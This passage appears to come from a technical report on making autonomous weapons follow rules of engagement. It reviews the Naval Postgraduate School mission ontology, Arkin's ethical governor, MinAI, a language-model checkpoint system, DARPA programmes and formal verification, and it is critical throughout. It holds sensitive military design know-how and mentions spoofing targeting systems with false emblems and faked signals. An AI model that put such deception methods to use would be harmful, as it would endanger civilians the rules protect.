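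Other rules have simple logic but rely on a condition that is hard to establish. "Do not attack a vehicle displaying a red cross" takes one line of code, but it depends on the classifier to detect the red cross, and rewriting the rule will not make that detection more reliable.

"Hostile intent" is harder still, because the difficulty lies in its meaning. Roughly, it means that somebody is about to use force. A programmer might replace it with "a boat within 500 metres, approaching at more than 20 knots". A fisherman hurrying home would meet that condition, while an attacker who approached slowly would not. In October 2000, al-Qaeda attackers in Yemen bombed the American destroyer USS *Cole* from a disguised small boat. A sailor judging intent can consider an unanswered radio call, odd behaviour on deck, a warning from the day before, or something nobody thought to list. Speed and distance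 are useful evidence of intent, but a program that defines intent by them will ignore all other evidence.

### Replacing "excessive" with a number

Suppose a planning staff replaces the rule of proportionality with the condition "expected civilian deaths do not exceed three". A program can then check the condition if it receives an estimate of those deaths.

A rule that counts only expected deaths leaves out military advantage, which the law weighs against the harm. Three expected deaths would count the same whether the target was a tank about to fire on a trapped battalion or one that had broken down miles from the fighting. In the headquarters example from *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the assumed limit of twenty deaths made sense only for that target. The staff could divide expected deaths by a score for military advantage, but someone would have to produce that score.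 Destroying a tank on a bridge may bring a large advantage at noon and very little an hour later, when the battle has moved on.

Averages also lose information. An attack that is certain to kill two civilians has the same expected number of deaths as one with a 95 percent chance of killing nobody and a 5 percent chance of killing forty (0.05 × 40 = 2). The rule therefore treats them identically, though a commander might well not. The count also leaves out injuries and damage to civilian property, which the law includes.

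A numerical limit can easily be treated as permission for any harm up to that limit. If waiting ten minutes would let a bus leave the road, the duty to take precautions may require the attacker to wait, but the numerical rule would permit an immediate attack if the estimate was three or below.

A numerical limit on estimated deaths can still restrict what a subordinate or a machine may do without asking. The program could refuse any attack above the limit and refer it to a commander, while attacks below the limit would still need a human judgement of proportionality. Nobody would then mistake the limit for a definition of "excessive". The condition should also keep a plain name, such as "estimated deaths: three or fewer".

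### The Mission Execution Ontology

The most developed public attempt to write checkable orders for military robots comes from the Naval Postgraduate School in California, and grew out of experiments with underwater vehicles. In the 1990s the researchers gave a vehicle called Phoenix a program meant to reason like a submarine commander, using a logic that can make statements about all or some objects. The program worked well at sea, but Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, report that the team concluded from the experience that nobody could, in general, prove such reasoning correct for a given mission. For its successor, Aries, the team used a fixed set of steps with fixed moves between them, and was able to check every possible outcome. Neither vehicle had ethical constraints in its software. The team began to work on those in the 2010s, as robots became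 larger and more powerful.

Under the resulting method, planners divide a mission into phases, each with a goal. They specify what the vehicle does next if a phase succeeds, fails or ends in a third outcome, which the team calls "exception" or "constraint". The third outcome mainly means that continuing would break a constraint, but in 2017 Brutzman and colleagues also used it for phases that run out of time and for cases where the vehicle can't determine whether it has succeeded or failed. The method therefore lets planners account for uncertainty, but they still have to choose a sensible response to it. A rule of engagement can enter the plan as a test of whether a goal has been met, a limit on delegated authority or a constraint such as a safe zone.

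The planners then write the mission in a controlled vocabulary called the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language. It has a fixed set of terms, close to ordinary naval usage, so that an officer and a robot can work from the same text. Checking takes place before the mission, in several steps:

1. Software checks the form of the order: whether the terms are in the vocabulary, whether numbers are in range and whether the parts are in the right places.
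2. A translator converts the order into statements for the Mission Execution Ontology. An ontology in this sense is a formal description of the kinds of things in a subject, here missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, and of how they can be related.
3. Reasoning software looks for missing prerequisites and contradictions, such as a goal that the assigned vehicle has no means of carrying out.
4. The team runs the mission in a simulator, corrects the order and repeats the process.

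In their 2022 paper, Brutzman and colleagues say that the ontology can be used to prove that the chosen vehicles can complete the goals, that no possible run of the mission breaks a constraint and that at least one run might succeed. The claim about constraints is much narrower than a guarantee of lawful conduct. The *canIdentify* entry in the ontology records that a vehicle can recognise when it is about to violate a given constraint, and the method assumes that this is correct. The method also leaves the meaning of each constraint, and the signs of an imminent breach, to text and diagrams outside the ontology. If a drone is wrongly recorded as able to recognise hospital ships, the proof will still succeed.

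Checking for completeness has also been awkward because the team wrote the ontology in a language designed for the web, where a missing statement may just not have been published yet. If a rule requires every mission to have an authorising officer and an order names none, the reasoning software may infer that an unnamed officer exists instead of reporting an error. If a rule allows only one officer and the order names two, the software may conclude that both names belong to the same person. These inferences are reasonable for a web page but dangerous for an attack order. In 2022 the team was exploring another language, built to test whether data have a required form, to avoid them.

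### What the naval trials showed

The 2020 project, which Raytheon Missiles & Defense funded, applied the method to four scenarios:

- **Sailor overboard.** A robot near the ship finds a sailor in the water and tracks the sailor until rescue.
- **Lifeboat.** A robot does similar work far from the ship, where it may lose radio contact.
- **Pirates.** Armed robots protect a merchant ship from small boats. They issue warnings, and a human commander must confirm the identification and order any lethal force.
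- **Hospital ship.** An enemy makes a hospital ship appear to give off a warship's electronic signals, hoping to provoke an attack on it.

The researchers worked through the hospital ship scenario twice. In one version, a swarm of robots attacks in direct response to the signals, which the report describes as a war crime. In the other, the robots compare the signals with other information and need a human to confirm the identification and authorise force. Authorisation does not come, so the robots hold fire, report the threat and start looking for whoever is responsible.

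The comparison shows that planners can write the safer procedure down and follow its logic. It is poor evidence of how often the procedure would prevent a real attack. The researchers decided in advance that the further checks and the human would not be deceived, and the second version differs from the first in both respects, so the scenario can't show how much either contributes. Nor do the pirate and hospital ship scenarios test a machine that decides alone to kill, because a person has to authorise force. (Elsewhere the report allows for authorisation in advance, which would make the rule much weaker.)

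For the sailor overboard mission, the team had run an eight-phase simulation interactively, with a person supplying the outcome of each phase and the program responding with the next step. This tests the plan but not the robot's sensing. If no phase repeats, eight phases with three outcomes each give at most 3⁸, or 6,561, sequences, few enough for a computer to try them all. Brutzman and colleagues listed automatic testing of every sequence as future work, along with field experiments. They also wrote that demonstrations of the method were still needed for all the missions, including the check of ethical constraints in the ontology.

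The trials revealed most about the vocabulary. It had no suitable term for scanning the sea for vessels, so the planners had to use "SampleEnvironment", a goal meant for something else. "MonitorTransmissions" did not distinguish sending from receiving. The lifeboat mission showed that several constraints can apply at once but take careful thought to combine, and the pirate mission showed that repeated steps need a human checkpoint so that the plan does not get stuck. A written, checkable order is supposed to expose such faults before anyone depends on it. Proving that a program follows the order requires other techniques, such as model checking, in which software explores every state the program can reach.

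Brutzman and colleagues conclude that human commanders can keep control of robots over long distances and periods through well-defined orders and secure communications. Their work gives some support to that conclusion as it applies to control over the sequence of tasks. They also say that machine learning may help to identify ships but is unsuitable for applying rules of engagement, so they divide the work as the split design does. The ontology improves the rules half of that design but not the recognition half.

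### Pairing each paragraph with a rule

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which Blycha and colleagues proposed in 2026, handles vague language differently. It is a scheme for governing AI agents of all kinds, from purchasing software to drones, through legal documents that a computer can partly execute. A component called the legal interlock checks each proposed act against the document before the agent carries it out. When a clause is written as a fixed rule, the same input always gives the same decision, as with a rule-checker.

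Blycha and colleagues distinguish two ways of drafting. In the "unified method", the code must restate the text's meaning, so a word like "reasonable" has to become a set of rules. In the "paired method", which they prefer, the text stays unchanged and the drafter attaches a rule that need not mean the same thing. Their example is an agent that buys cinema tickets and must act "as a good agent". The attached rule makes it call home five times a day for instructions and buy nothing if no one answers. They argue that the usual objection, that nobody can write reasonableness as code, applies only to the unified method.

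That is right, but it leaves a person or a court to decide later whether the agent was a good one. An agent passes the check by making its five calls and following its instructions. Deciding later is acceptable for cinema tickets, but not for attacks. If an order paired "harm must not be excessive" with "estimated deaths: three or fewer", a weapon could stay within the numerical limit and still carry out an unlawful attack, killing people before anyone judged whether the harm was excessive.

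The scheme partly addresses this problem by letting drafters also appoint an evaluator, which may be a person, a model or both, to compare each act with the original wording before it happens. The interlock can allow an act, deny it, escalate it to a responsible person or forward it to a central server for a decision, so acts that satisfy the rule but appear to conflict with the wording can go to a person. If the evaluator is a learned model, however, its judgments of what is "excessive" need testing, and the designers again have a component whose correct output nobody has specified.

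In defence, Blycha and colleagues would apply the paired method to the mission plan. A planner drafts the plan in the usual military format and pairs paragraphs of it with fixed rules. Each rule states a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice the system must give. An officer then approves the plan, which puts it into force and records who set its limits. For some classes of attack, the plan could require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer.

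Their worked example is a fictional search and rescue drone flying in mountains, where it is likely to lose radio contact. An onboard chip holds four of the rules and checks every manoeuvre against them, even without a link. A server applies two more rules to the drone's records once contact returns. An order withdrawing the drone's authority can't reach it while the link is down, so the plan also sets limits at which that authority lapses automatically. This is a sensible use of rules that translate well, and it involves no decision to use force.

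Blycha and colleagues admit substantial limits. The commander and the legal officer must still judge distinction and proportionality, and an evaluator may only inform those judgements. A system under the scheme still needs a weapons review. When the chip is out of contact, it works from the last information it received, and the paper doesn't specify how an interlock should behave when it can't reach the server. A rule doesn't cover matters its drafter forgot, and bad drafting "can cause more harm than it prevents". The scheme also rejects data that fail a check of origin or integrity, but the classifier can still mistake a farm truck for a tank in a genuine, unaltered image.

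The paper calls its claims that the scheme prevents certain failures design claims, which still need a formal specification. Simulations under way at a supercomputing facility compare the harm that AI agents cause with and without the scheme. Later papers are to report the results and apply the scheme to lethal autonomous weapons.

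## Ways to join a learned recogniser to a rule-checker

Once an order has been written as rules, designers must decide how much should depend on the classifier. They can use its labels as reasons to attack, or only as reasons to call off an attack. Some researchers replace the fixed rule-checker with a language model that reads the rules as text. The classifier must meet different requirements in each arrangement.

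### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology described a working prototype of the ethical governor in 2009, which they named after the governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. One program controls the robot and proposes actions, including attacks. The governor sits between that program and the weapons, and either passes an attack on or suppresses it. When it suppresses one, it reports the rule responsible to the operator and the planning software.

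Each proposed attack goes through these steps:

1. Perception software gives each object a class, such as "combatant", and a certainty. The governor compares the certainty with a threshold that people set for that class before the mission.
2. An evidence generator combines the result with maps and mission data to produce logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
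3. A logic program evaluates the prohibitions. All of them must be false, or the governor suppresses the attack.
4. The same program evaluates the obligations, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". At least one must be true, or the governor suppresses the attack.
5. A proportionality step searches for a weapon and a release position that would keep the expected harm acceptable. If it finds none, the governor suppresses the attack.

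An object below the threshold is not a permitted target, but the robot may manoeuvre to see it better. The evidence generator discards its old statements and starts again whenever the control program proposes another action.

The fourth step makes the governor stricter than the sample rule for the road, which allowed an attack whenever certain conditions held. The governor allows an attack only if the rules of engagement require one. It also leaves less room for discretion. A commander who is permitted to attack a convoy can let it pass, but once the governor has found an obligation to attack, no prohibition and an acceptable level of harm, the attack follows. People exercise judgement earlier, when they authorise lethal force, accept responsibility for it and choose which rules are active.

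The prototype keeps prohibitions from the law of armed conflict in a permanent store, which people can change only with a two-key permission. Rules for the mission go in a temporary store. Each rule has a description in ordinary language beside its logical form, and the two can differ. According to one description, the law forbids attacks on cultural property, but the matching formula forbids attacks on any recognised target *near* a cultural landmark. In one test, the simulated drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and this formula stopped an attack that the law might have allowed.

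To assess proportionality, the governor starts with the most effective weapon and tries different release positions. It discards any position that would break a prohibition, estimates the deaths and structural damage for the rest, and keeps the least harmful. It then checks the expected collateral damage against a table of limits based on the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. The table permits no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, and medium damage at levels 3 and 4. If the expected damage exceeds the limit, the governor tries a less effective weapon.

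Unlike a fixed limit on civilian deaths, the table takes some account of what the attack is meant to achieve. At level 5, however, it permits even high collateral damage, so no harm to civilians could count as excessive, which is inconsistent with the law. The designers described the values as purely hypothetical.

### The convoy, the hospital and the taxi

In the best-known test, a simulated drone flies a set route and is authorised to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two marked zones. The necessity level is 2. In the second zone the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital a short distance to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The control program proposes an attack because its designers set it to do so for every enemy target it recognised.

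No prohibition applies, but the obligation to engage enemy convoys does, so the governor moves on to proportionality. It rejects release positions that would damage the hospital, because the law forbids this, and positions that would damage the apartment building, because the harm would be too great for a level 2 target. It then finds a position from which a bomb would damage neither building. Every position still endangers the taxi, and the governor permits an attack that may kill the people inside.

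The rules protect the hospital less than the cemetery. Being near a cultural landmark was enough to stop an attack, whereas being near a hospital only ruled out some ways of carrying it out. An advantage of writing the rules down is that a reviewer can spot this difference and might well want to reverse it.

The test began with a convoy that the software had already recognised as hostile. The designers called accurate target discrimination, with a measure of uncertainty, "a major assumption" of their research, and they had not yet chosen methods for weighing evidence from outside sources. Their simulations show that the logic and the search can produce the intended answer from correct statements, but not how often a real drone would have such statements.

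More recently, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, use the convoy as an example of a test case that a simulator could vary many times. Some civilian research makes the same assumption. Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)*, built a simulated drone that inspects objects, delivers packages and sprays garden beds. Its logic program forbids spraying when a person is too close. They describe the drone's decisions as "guaranteed to be correct", but for the inspection task the program took the facts about each object directly from the simulator, so the guarantee covers only the reasoning.

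### A classifier that can only stop an attack

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose giving the machine much less to do. People choose the target through the normal military process, and the weapon's own software looks for protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites, and people who are surrendering or otherwise out of the fight. If it detects any of these in the area the attack would affect, and the planners did not expect it there, the weapon aborts the attack despite its order.

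They call this "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, and contrast it with "maximally-just" designs. They consider Arkin's governor the most advanced prototype of a maximally-just design. A weapon whose only autonomous function is this veto would be semi-autonomous under the U.S. definition, since an operator has selected its target.

Galliott and Scholz object to the fuller design mainly because it is complex. The governor has to work out everything that is permissible, including proportionality, from many inputs and rules that may conflict. They argue that this creates more opportunities to introduce fatal errors than MinAI, which has only a short, fixed list of things it must not hit. They add that MinAI keeps moral decisions closer to the people who make them, and that operators who rely on a machine for hard choices may lose the ability to make those choices themselves. In their view, armed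 forces have a duty to build the minimal version, while the fuller one is at best optional and might even be unethical.

They also argue that the fuller design is too far off because learned systems do well in controlled settings but badly in open ones, are hard to explain, and need computers that may never be small or cheap enough for a disposable weapon. This argument holds up less well today, and it is largely an objection to artificial general intelligence, which the governor does not use, since its rules are fixed logic. The argument from complexity is stronger, especially against the proportionality step, which depends on estimates of blast, building damage and the number of people present.

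MinAI also has a gap. Its proponents cite a guided bomb that hit a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing as the kind of incident that AI in weapons might prevent. But a passenger train carries no protective emblem, is not a fixed site and cannot surrender, so a classifier limited to emblems, fixed sites and surrender would let the bomb continue. Designers could add trains, then buses, then crowds, but each addition makes the list less minimal and recognition harder.

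If a red cross stops the weapon, an enemy could protect an ammunition store by painting one on it. Galliott and Scholz reply that this would be perfidy, which is illegal, and that a false emblem might even help the attacker, who could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. Their more important answer is that the weapon aborts only for an unexpected emblem. If planners already know about a false one, they can take it into account when they choose the target, and the weapon will not abort because of it. The weapon also keeps a log so that people can review what happened.

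That works for emblems that planners have seen and investigated. A false emblem that appears after launch is unexpected, so the weapon aborts and the deception succeeds. The attacker loses a strike, which may matter a great deal if the store was supplying an assault, but no civilian is worse off in that attack. The opposite mistake, in which planners wrongly decide that a real hospital's emblem is false, is more troubling because the weapon will treat the emblem as expected and the veto won't protect the hospital.

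They also argue that if an enemy damages the weapon's sensors in self-defence, the target is not behaving like a humanitarian object, so the weapon no longer needs its protective function. That does not follow, because soldiers who defend themselves may be standing next to a clinic, which keeps its protection whatever they do.

Galliott and Scholz discuss research in which altered markings made a classifier misread stop signs. A second team tested a detector, which must first find the sign in the scene, and found no errors. Galliott and Scholz take this as evidence that the danger outside the laboratory is smaller than press reports suggested. They accept that the question needs more research, and want states to share images and code so that many people can test the software.

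### Rules that a language model interprets

A third approach leaves the rules in ordinary language. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues tested it on a simulated military checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones, ground vehicles and robots (*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, 2026). The system has thirty written rules, ten of them rules of engagement. One forbids violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, and under another, an operator's instructions cannot override the rules.

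When a command or alert arrives, a search program scores every rule by how closely its wording resembles the message and selects the top three. The system puts these into a prompt with the message and the current position and status of each machine. A language model then returns a list of actions in a fixed format. Before any machine moves, a "JudgeLLM", which is the same language model with different instructions, assesses whether the plan complies with the rules. After the machines have moved, the JudgeLLM checks their reported positions to see whether the plan worked.

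The team ran four small open models on an ordinary desktop processor and gave each one ten typed commands. Some commands were routine, such as moving a drone to the east gate. Others described two vehicles approaching at once or the loss of a drone. One was a deliberate trap that ordered everything to the east gate immediately, although the rules require at least one machine at every gate.

Solanki and colleagues scored the results in two ways. The strict score required every action to be correct and every rule to hold, while the hybrid score used the JudgeLLM's overall verdict, which could pass a run despite small departures. Gemma-2B, the smallest model, scored 100 percent on both and took 4.17 seconds on average from command to completion. LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B fell between the best and worst models, with LLaMA scoring 80 percent on the hybrid measure and 70 percent on the strict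 one. Qwen-2.5-7B did worst and took longest, at 6.79 seconds. On the hybrid measure, it failed every command involving unknown vehicles, simultaneous events or policy limits.

These scores are weak evidence for a safety function. Ten commands are too few to establish a low failure rate, and for the hybrid score each model graded its own output. The paper also gives Gemma-2B an F1 score of 0.95 for mission outcomes, without explaining how that fits with success on every command. (F1 combines false positives and false negatives in one figure, and a perfect score is 1.) The test also did not involve recognition, since the models read sentences such as "An unknown vehicle is approaching the west gate" and no classifier had to find the vehicle in an image.

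The check that an action complies with the rules is not deterministic, though the system has some fixed checks, for instance on the format of the model's answer. A language model generates its answer one piece at a time, by assigning a probability to each possible next piece and then choosing one. The researchers used their software's default settings, which ordinarily make that choice partly random. The same alert can therefore produce different plans on different runs, and the JudgeLLM's verdict can vary in the same way.

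Developers can remove most of this randomness by always taking the most probable piece. The output would then be largely repeatable but not necessarily correct, and nobody has a specification to check it against. Slightly different wording could still change the result. It could also change which three rules the search program selects, so the model may judge a plan without receiving the rule that forbids it. A fixed rule-checker evaluates every active rule each time.

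Another difficulty is that rules can conflict. One of the thirty rules requires each gate to have at least one machine "at all times". Another forbids redeploying all the machines "unless a confirmed threat requires it", which implies that sometimes they may all go. A programmer coding these rules would have to decide which one prevails, whereas a language model can resolve the conflict differently each time without anyone noticing the conflict.

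Language models can help write the rules without taking part in the decision. *NEUROSYMLAND* (2026) describes a system that chooses landing sites for drones. A language model helps draft the rules beforehand, people inspect and validate them, and only the fixed rules run in flight. According to the paper, consulting a learned model during the flight makes deterministic analysis and certification harder. The same division of work would suit an attack order, with a model proposing the conditions and officers and lawyers approving them before the pre-mission checks.

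### What each design needs from the classifier

| Design | Who chooses the target | What the software must recognise | If it misses a protected person or site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | The weapon, within its orders | Enemy forces, protected sites, civilians, surrender and wounds | An attack that no person individually chose may go ahead |
| MinAI | People | Unexpected emblems, protected sites and signs of surrender | The attack goes ahead as people ordered it |
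| Language model at a checkpoint | A person or an alert sets the task, and the model chooses the action | Whatever the alerts describe, including identity and intent | The model plans from a false or incomplete description |

The governor requires the most from the recogniser, because it uses recognition both to enable attacks and to block them. A truck that the software wrongly labels as part of an enemy convoy can become a target, and a taxi that it misses is left out of the estimate of harm. The governor also needs certainty scores that match how often the recogniser is right, or its threshold offers little protection.

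MinAI is much more tolerant of errors. If its classifier misses a hospital, the result is the same as if the weapon had no classifier, provided that people have not become less careful because they rely on it. Designers can therefore set a low threshold and accept false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 1,000 planned attacks would hit a protected site that nobody expected. If the classifier detects nine of them and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of the other 990, it would abort about 29 attacks, about 20 of them lawful. Many commanders might accept that. With a false alarm rate of 20 percent, it would stop nearly 200 lawful attacks, and commanders would probably ask for a way to turn it off.

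The checkpoint system is the hardest to assess in this respect because its designers started from an existing description. Its rules require more than those of the other two systems, including confirmed hostile intent, but they don't specify a threshold or what evidence would count as confirmation.

### DARPA's neuro-symbolic programmes

The U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has tried to integrate the two kinds of software more closely through its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) programme, which dates from 2022. Neuro-symbolic systems combine learned networks with explicit logic. DARPA (2022) explained that learned systems lack transparency and robustness, while symbolic systems can be assured but cope badly with real-world uncertainty.

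DARPA's programme outline, *ANSR*, adds that a backup system that takes over when the learned part fails can keep a vehicle safe, but that the mission may fail if it takes over too often. The agency hypothesises that learned systems would make fewer mistakes if they could use background knowledge. It calls a system trustworthy if the system withstands disturbances and attacks, comes with evidence about safety and risk, and behaves predictably with respect to some specification.

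The programme's tasks involve searching rather than attacking. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) lists teams from universities and companies and sets out three phases, beginning with game-like simulations and ending with a live exercise of surveillance by a fully autonomous system. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes the test environment, which produced more than 9,000 variations of search missions with snow, fog, wind and camera noise. A mission can include zones that the drone must never enter and descriptions that distinguish similar objects, such as a car with a garage on its right.

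*NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024), from Monash University, reports detailed results for a simulated drone that searched a neighbourhood of 500 by 500 metres for particular cars, such as a red SUV, in five minutes. Learned models detect cars and estimate their colour and type. A symbolic "world model" then combines sightings of the same car from different angles and discards impossible ones, such as a car inside a wall. A planning program chooses the route and avoids keep-out zones.

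The system found 61.8 percent of the cars on average, against 29.6 percent for a baseline that combined a standard detector with a standard route planner. Without the world model, it found 40.3 percent. This is evidence that explicit knowledge can improve recognition as well as restrict how its results are used. The governor's rules use the classifier's output unchanged.

Even so, the full system missed more than a third of the cars, and about three in ten of its frame-by-frame reports were wrong. That might be good enough for a search, where a person can check each report, but it would be very poor for an enabling condition in a weapon. Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only in simulation and relied on accurate position and depth data. The drone also started with a correct map of walls, trees and roads.

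ANSR's budget has since fallen from 19 million dollars in the 2025 fiscal year to 4 million in 2026, according to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), which attributes the fall to a reorganisation and, probably, to the programme nearing completion.

DARPA's newer programme, CLARA, is closer to targeting. DARPA's *CLARA* criticises the usual practice of tacking a reasoning component onto a learned model, because it gives only limited assurance. That criticism applies to the governor, which its own designers called largely "a bolt-on component". Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, says one possible use is to combine object-detecting sensors, rules of engagement and estimates of a weapon's effects. He wants guardrails "built into models, not tacked on outside", such as a rule against targeting anything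 too close to a school bus.

CLARA requires that software can automatically prove each of a system's conclusions in a form people can follow, and that the system's error rate is no higher than that of the best existing methods. DARPA (2026) expected work to begin on 22 June 2026, and the first phase lasts fifteen months, so the approach is still largely a plan.

Developers can build rules into the model by training the classifier together with the rules. In a split system, they teach the classifier what "hospital" means with labelled pictures of hospitals. In a jointly trained system, they may instead supply only the correct final decision, and the classifier learns concepts that lead to that decision under the rules. This can save a great deal of labelling, but the classifier may learn the wrong concepts even when the system reaches the right decisions, a fault called a reasoning shortcut.

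Suppose the rules prohibit attacks within the same safe distance of hospitals and school buses. If the classifier swaps the two labels, the program will still make every training decision correctly, because both labels lead to "not permitted". If the commander later increases the safe distance for hospitals only, the program will apply the new distance to buses and the old one to hospitals. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proposes using logic software before deployment to check whether the rules allow only one meaning for each learned concept. The hospital and bus rules would fail that check, and the developers would have to add labelled pictures or a rule that treats the two differently.

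## Proving that the rule-checker applies its rules correctly

The check for swapped labels works because logic software can examine every case that a set of rules allows, instead of a sample. Engineers can do the same for a rule-checker that stays separate from the classifier, since it reads a short list of statements and its logic is fixed. For a weapon, four properties are worth proving:

- The program never returns "permitted" when a listed prohibition is true.
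- It always returns an answer.
- Its rules never contradict one another.
- No command to attack reaches the weapon without passing the check.

### Checking all eight cases

Suppose the orders contain two rules. One permits an attack if the object is a tank and the commander has approved. The other forbids an attack if a hospital is nearby. The rules use three true-or-false conditions, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible cases.

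| Tank | Approved | Hospital nearby | Permission rule | Prohibition rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Permits | Forbids | Contradiction |
| Yes | Yes | No | Permits | – | Permitted |
| Yes | No | Yes | – | Forbids | Not permitted |
| Yes | No | No | – | – | No answer |
| No | Yes | Yes | – | Forbids | Not permitted |
| No | Yes | No | – | – | No answer |
| No | No | Yes | – | Forbids | Not permitted |
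| No | No | No | – | – | No answer |

A rule set is consistent if no case gets contradictory answers, and complete if every case gets an answer. This rule set is neither, but the drafters can fix both problems by adding that prohibitions override permissions and that anything not expressly permitted is forbidden. The program should then return "permitted" in exactly one case, an approved attack on a tank with no hospital nearby.

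A computer can run the program on all eight inputs and compare the answers with the repaired table. If a programmer typed OR instead of AND in the permission rule, the comparison will show that the program permits an attack on an approved object that is not a tank. A program that passes is correct for these rules because the test covers every possible input.

The number of cases grows quickly with the number of conditions but stays manageable for a short order. If each condition can be true, false or unknown, three conditions give 27 cases. Twenty conditions give about 3.5 billion cases, or about a million if "unknown" is excluded, and an ordinary computer can still work through either number. For larger sets, engineers use software that can rule out many cases at once.

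### Model checking

The table does not account for time. Suppose the rule-checker reads the commander's approval and returns "permitted", and the commander withdraws the approval just before the missile launches. The rule-checker gave the right answer for its inputs, but the missile still launched without approval.

Model checking is a way to find such faults. A state is a snapshot of everything the program has stored at one moment. The checking software starts from the first state, follows every possible next step, and continues until it finds no new states. It compares every path with a requirement written in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", so two of the requirements for a weapon might read:

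□(*fire* → *approved*)

□(*request* → ◇*answer*)

Two requirements are that the weapon fires only while an approval is in force and that every request for a decision eventually gets an answer. If some path through the model breaks a requirement, the software reports the steps that led there, called a counterexample, such as "approval arrives, program reads it, commander withdraws it, weapon fires". If no path does, engineers have proved the requirement for every possible run of the model. An eventual answer may still be too late for a weapon, so designers would also want a time limit.

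The method can also handle the categories of deontic logic. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), Ghosh and Smith used it on models that class each action as obligatory, permissible or forbidden.

Standard model checking examines a simplified description of the program, which may contain mistakes. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe an alternative that examines the program directly. Java Pathfinder, a tool for Java programs, runs the program on a virtual machine that can return to an earlier point and try another branch. This avoids errors introduced by the simplified description, but it is usually much slower.

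### An unmanned aircraft that ranks its options

Some of the most detailed work of this kind concerns civil unmanned aircraft. Webster, Fisher and colleagues began by checking a basic control system against a small selection of the Rules of the Air, which pilots must follow. The full regulations run to about 15,000 words, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) says that some passages can be read in several ways and that formalising the whole text would be impractical.

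Pilots also break the rules when they have to, for instance to save a life. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes a prototype designed to do this only when it has no better option. The prototype is a "belief-desire-intention" agent, a program that stores explicit statements about its situation (beliefs), its long-term aims (desires) and the aims it is currently pursuing (intentions). People write its plans in advance and specify the beliefs under which each plan applies, so an engineer can see which stored statements led to a decision.

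In normal flight, the agent uses plans that comply with the Rules of the Air. If none applies, or the one it has tried is not working, it requests new plans from a separate planning program. The planner labels each plan with the ethical principles it might breach, and the agent ranks the plans using an ordered list of those principles. It compares the most serious possible breaches first, then the next most serious if two plans tie.

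In one scenario, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up on a runway. Turning left risks damaging the aircraft and the runway lights, turning right risks hitting a member of staff, and going straight on risks hitting a manned aircraft. The agent turns left. In another, the aircraft is low on fuel and can land on an empty road or in a field with power lines. Either landing could damage critical infrastructure, but landing in the field also risks hitting objects on the ground, so the agent chooses the road.

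The proof covers a third scenario, in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules require a right turn, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans. A left turn breaks the rule on turning, a return to base risks a mid-air collision, and an emergency landing risks a collision and two other breaches. The researchers let the other aircraft appear or vanish at any point and let each plan succeed or fail, and the model checker explored every resulting sequence. They proved that whenever the agent chooses a plan that breaches a principle, every plan it has not yet tried breaches one at least as serious.

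The model had 54 states, and each of the four properties took 21 to 25 seconds to check on a desktop computer. Dennis and colleagues called the work preliminary and left open how well it would scale.

The proof takes the planner's labels as given, and in the prototype the researchers wrote the planner's answers by hand for each scenario. If a planner did not note that a left turn would take the aircraft over a crowd, the agent could choose that turn and the proof would still hold. The ranking also does not distinguish degrees of risk, so a slight risk of hitting a person counts the same as a near certainty.

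Choosing the "least bad" option would also be the wrong requirement for most weapons, because a weapon can usually hold fire, whereas an aircraft in flight has to do something. Dennis and colleagues assumed civilian use only, and contrasted their ranked principles, which the agent may breach, with the fixed prohibitions in Arkin's governor. For a weapon, the proof must show that any prohibition that applies stops the attack, however bad the alternatives look. This is also easier to check, because the program does not have to compare plans.

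### How quickly the numbers grow

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, show how demanding it can be to compare plans. They gave a small humanoid robot the job of protecting a second robot that stood in for a person, and used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as the rules for the test. The robot's decision module compared possible tasks by the danger to the person, the distance from the place the person had ordered the robot to go, and the danger to the robot itself.

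With two tasks, the model had 1,192 states and each proof took 43 to 52 seconds. With three tasks, the software had produced no result after a week, and the researchers stopped it. They then excluded some impossible inputs, which left 1,708,076 states, and the same proofs took 64 to 76 hours.

Before they excluded those inputs, the researchers had also tried to prove that the module would always choose a task. The checker quickly found a counterexample in which task 1 was safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1, and the module chose nothing. Real distances cannot form such a circle, and once the team excluded it, the proof succeeded in about three days.

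"It always answers" was therefore true only on the assumption that another component would supply suitable inputs. Such an assumption needs its own evidence, and Bremner and colleagues point to software that can detect violations of it during use. For a weapon, a simpler precaution is to have the checker answer "not permitted" whenever its inputs make no sense.

### What the program believes and what is true

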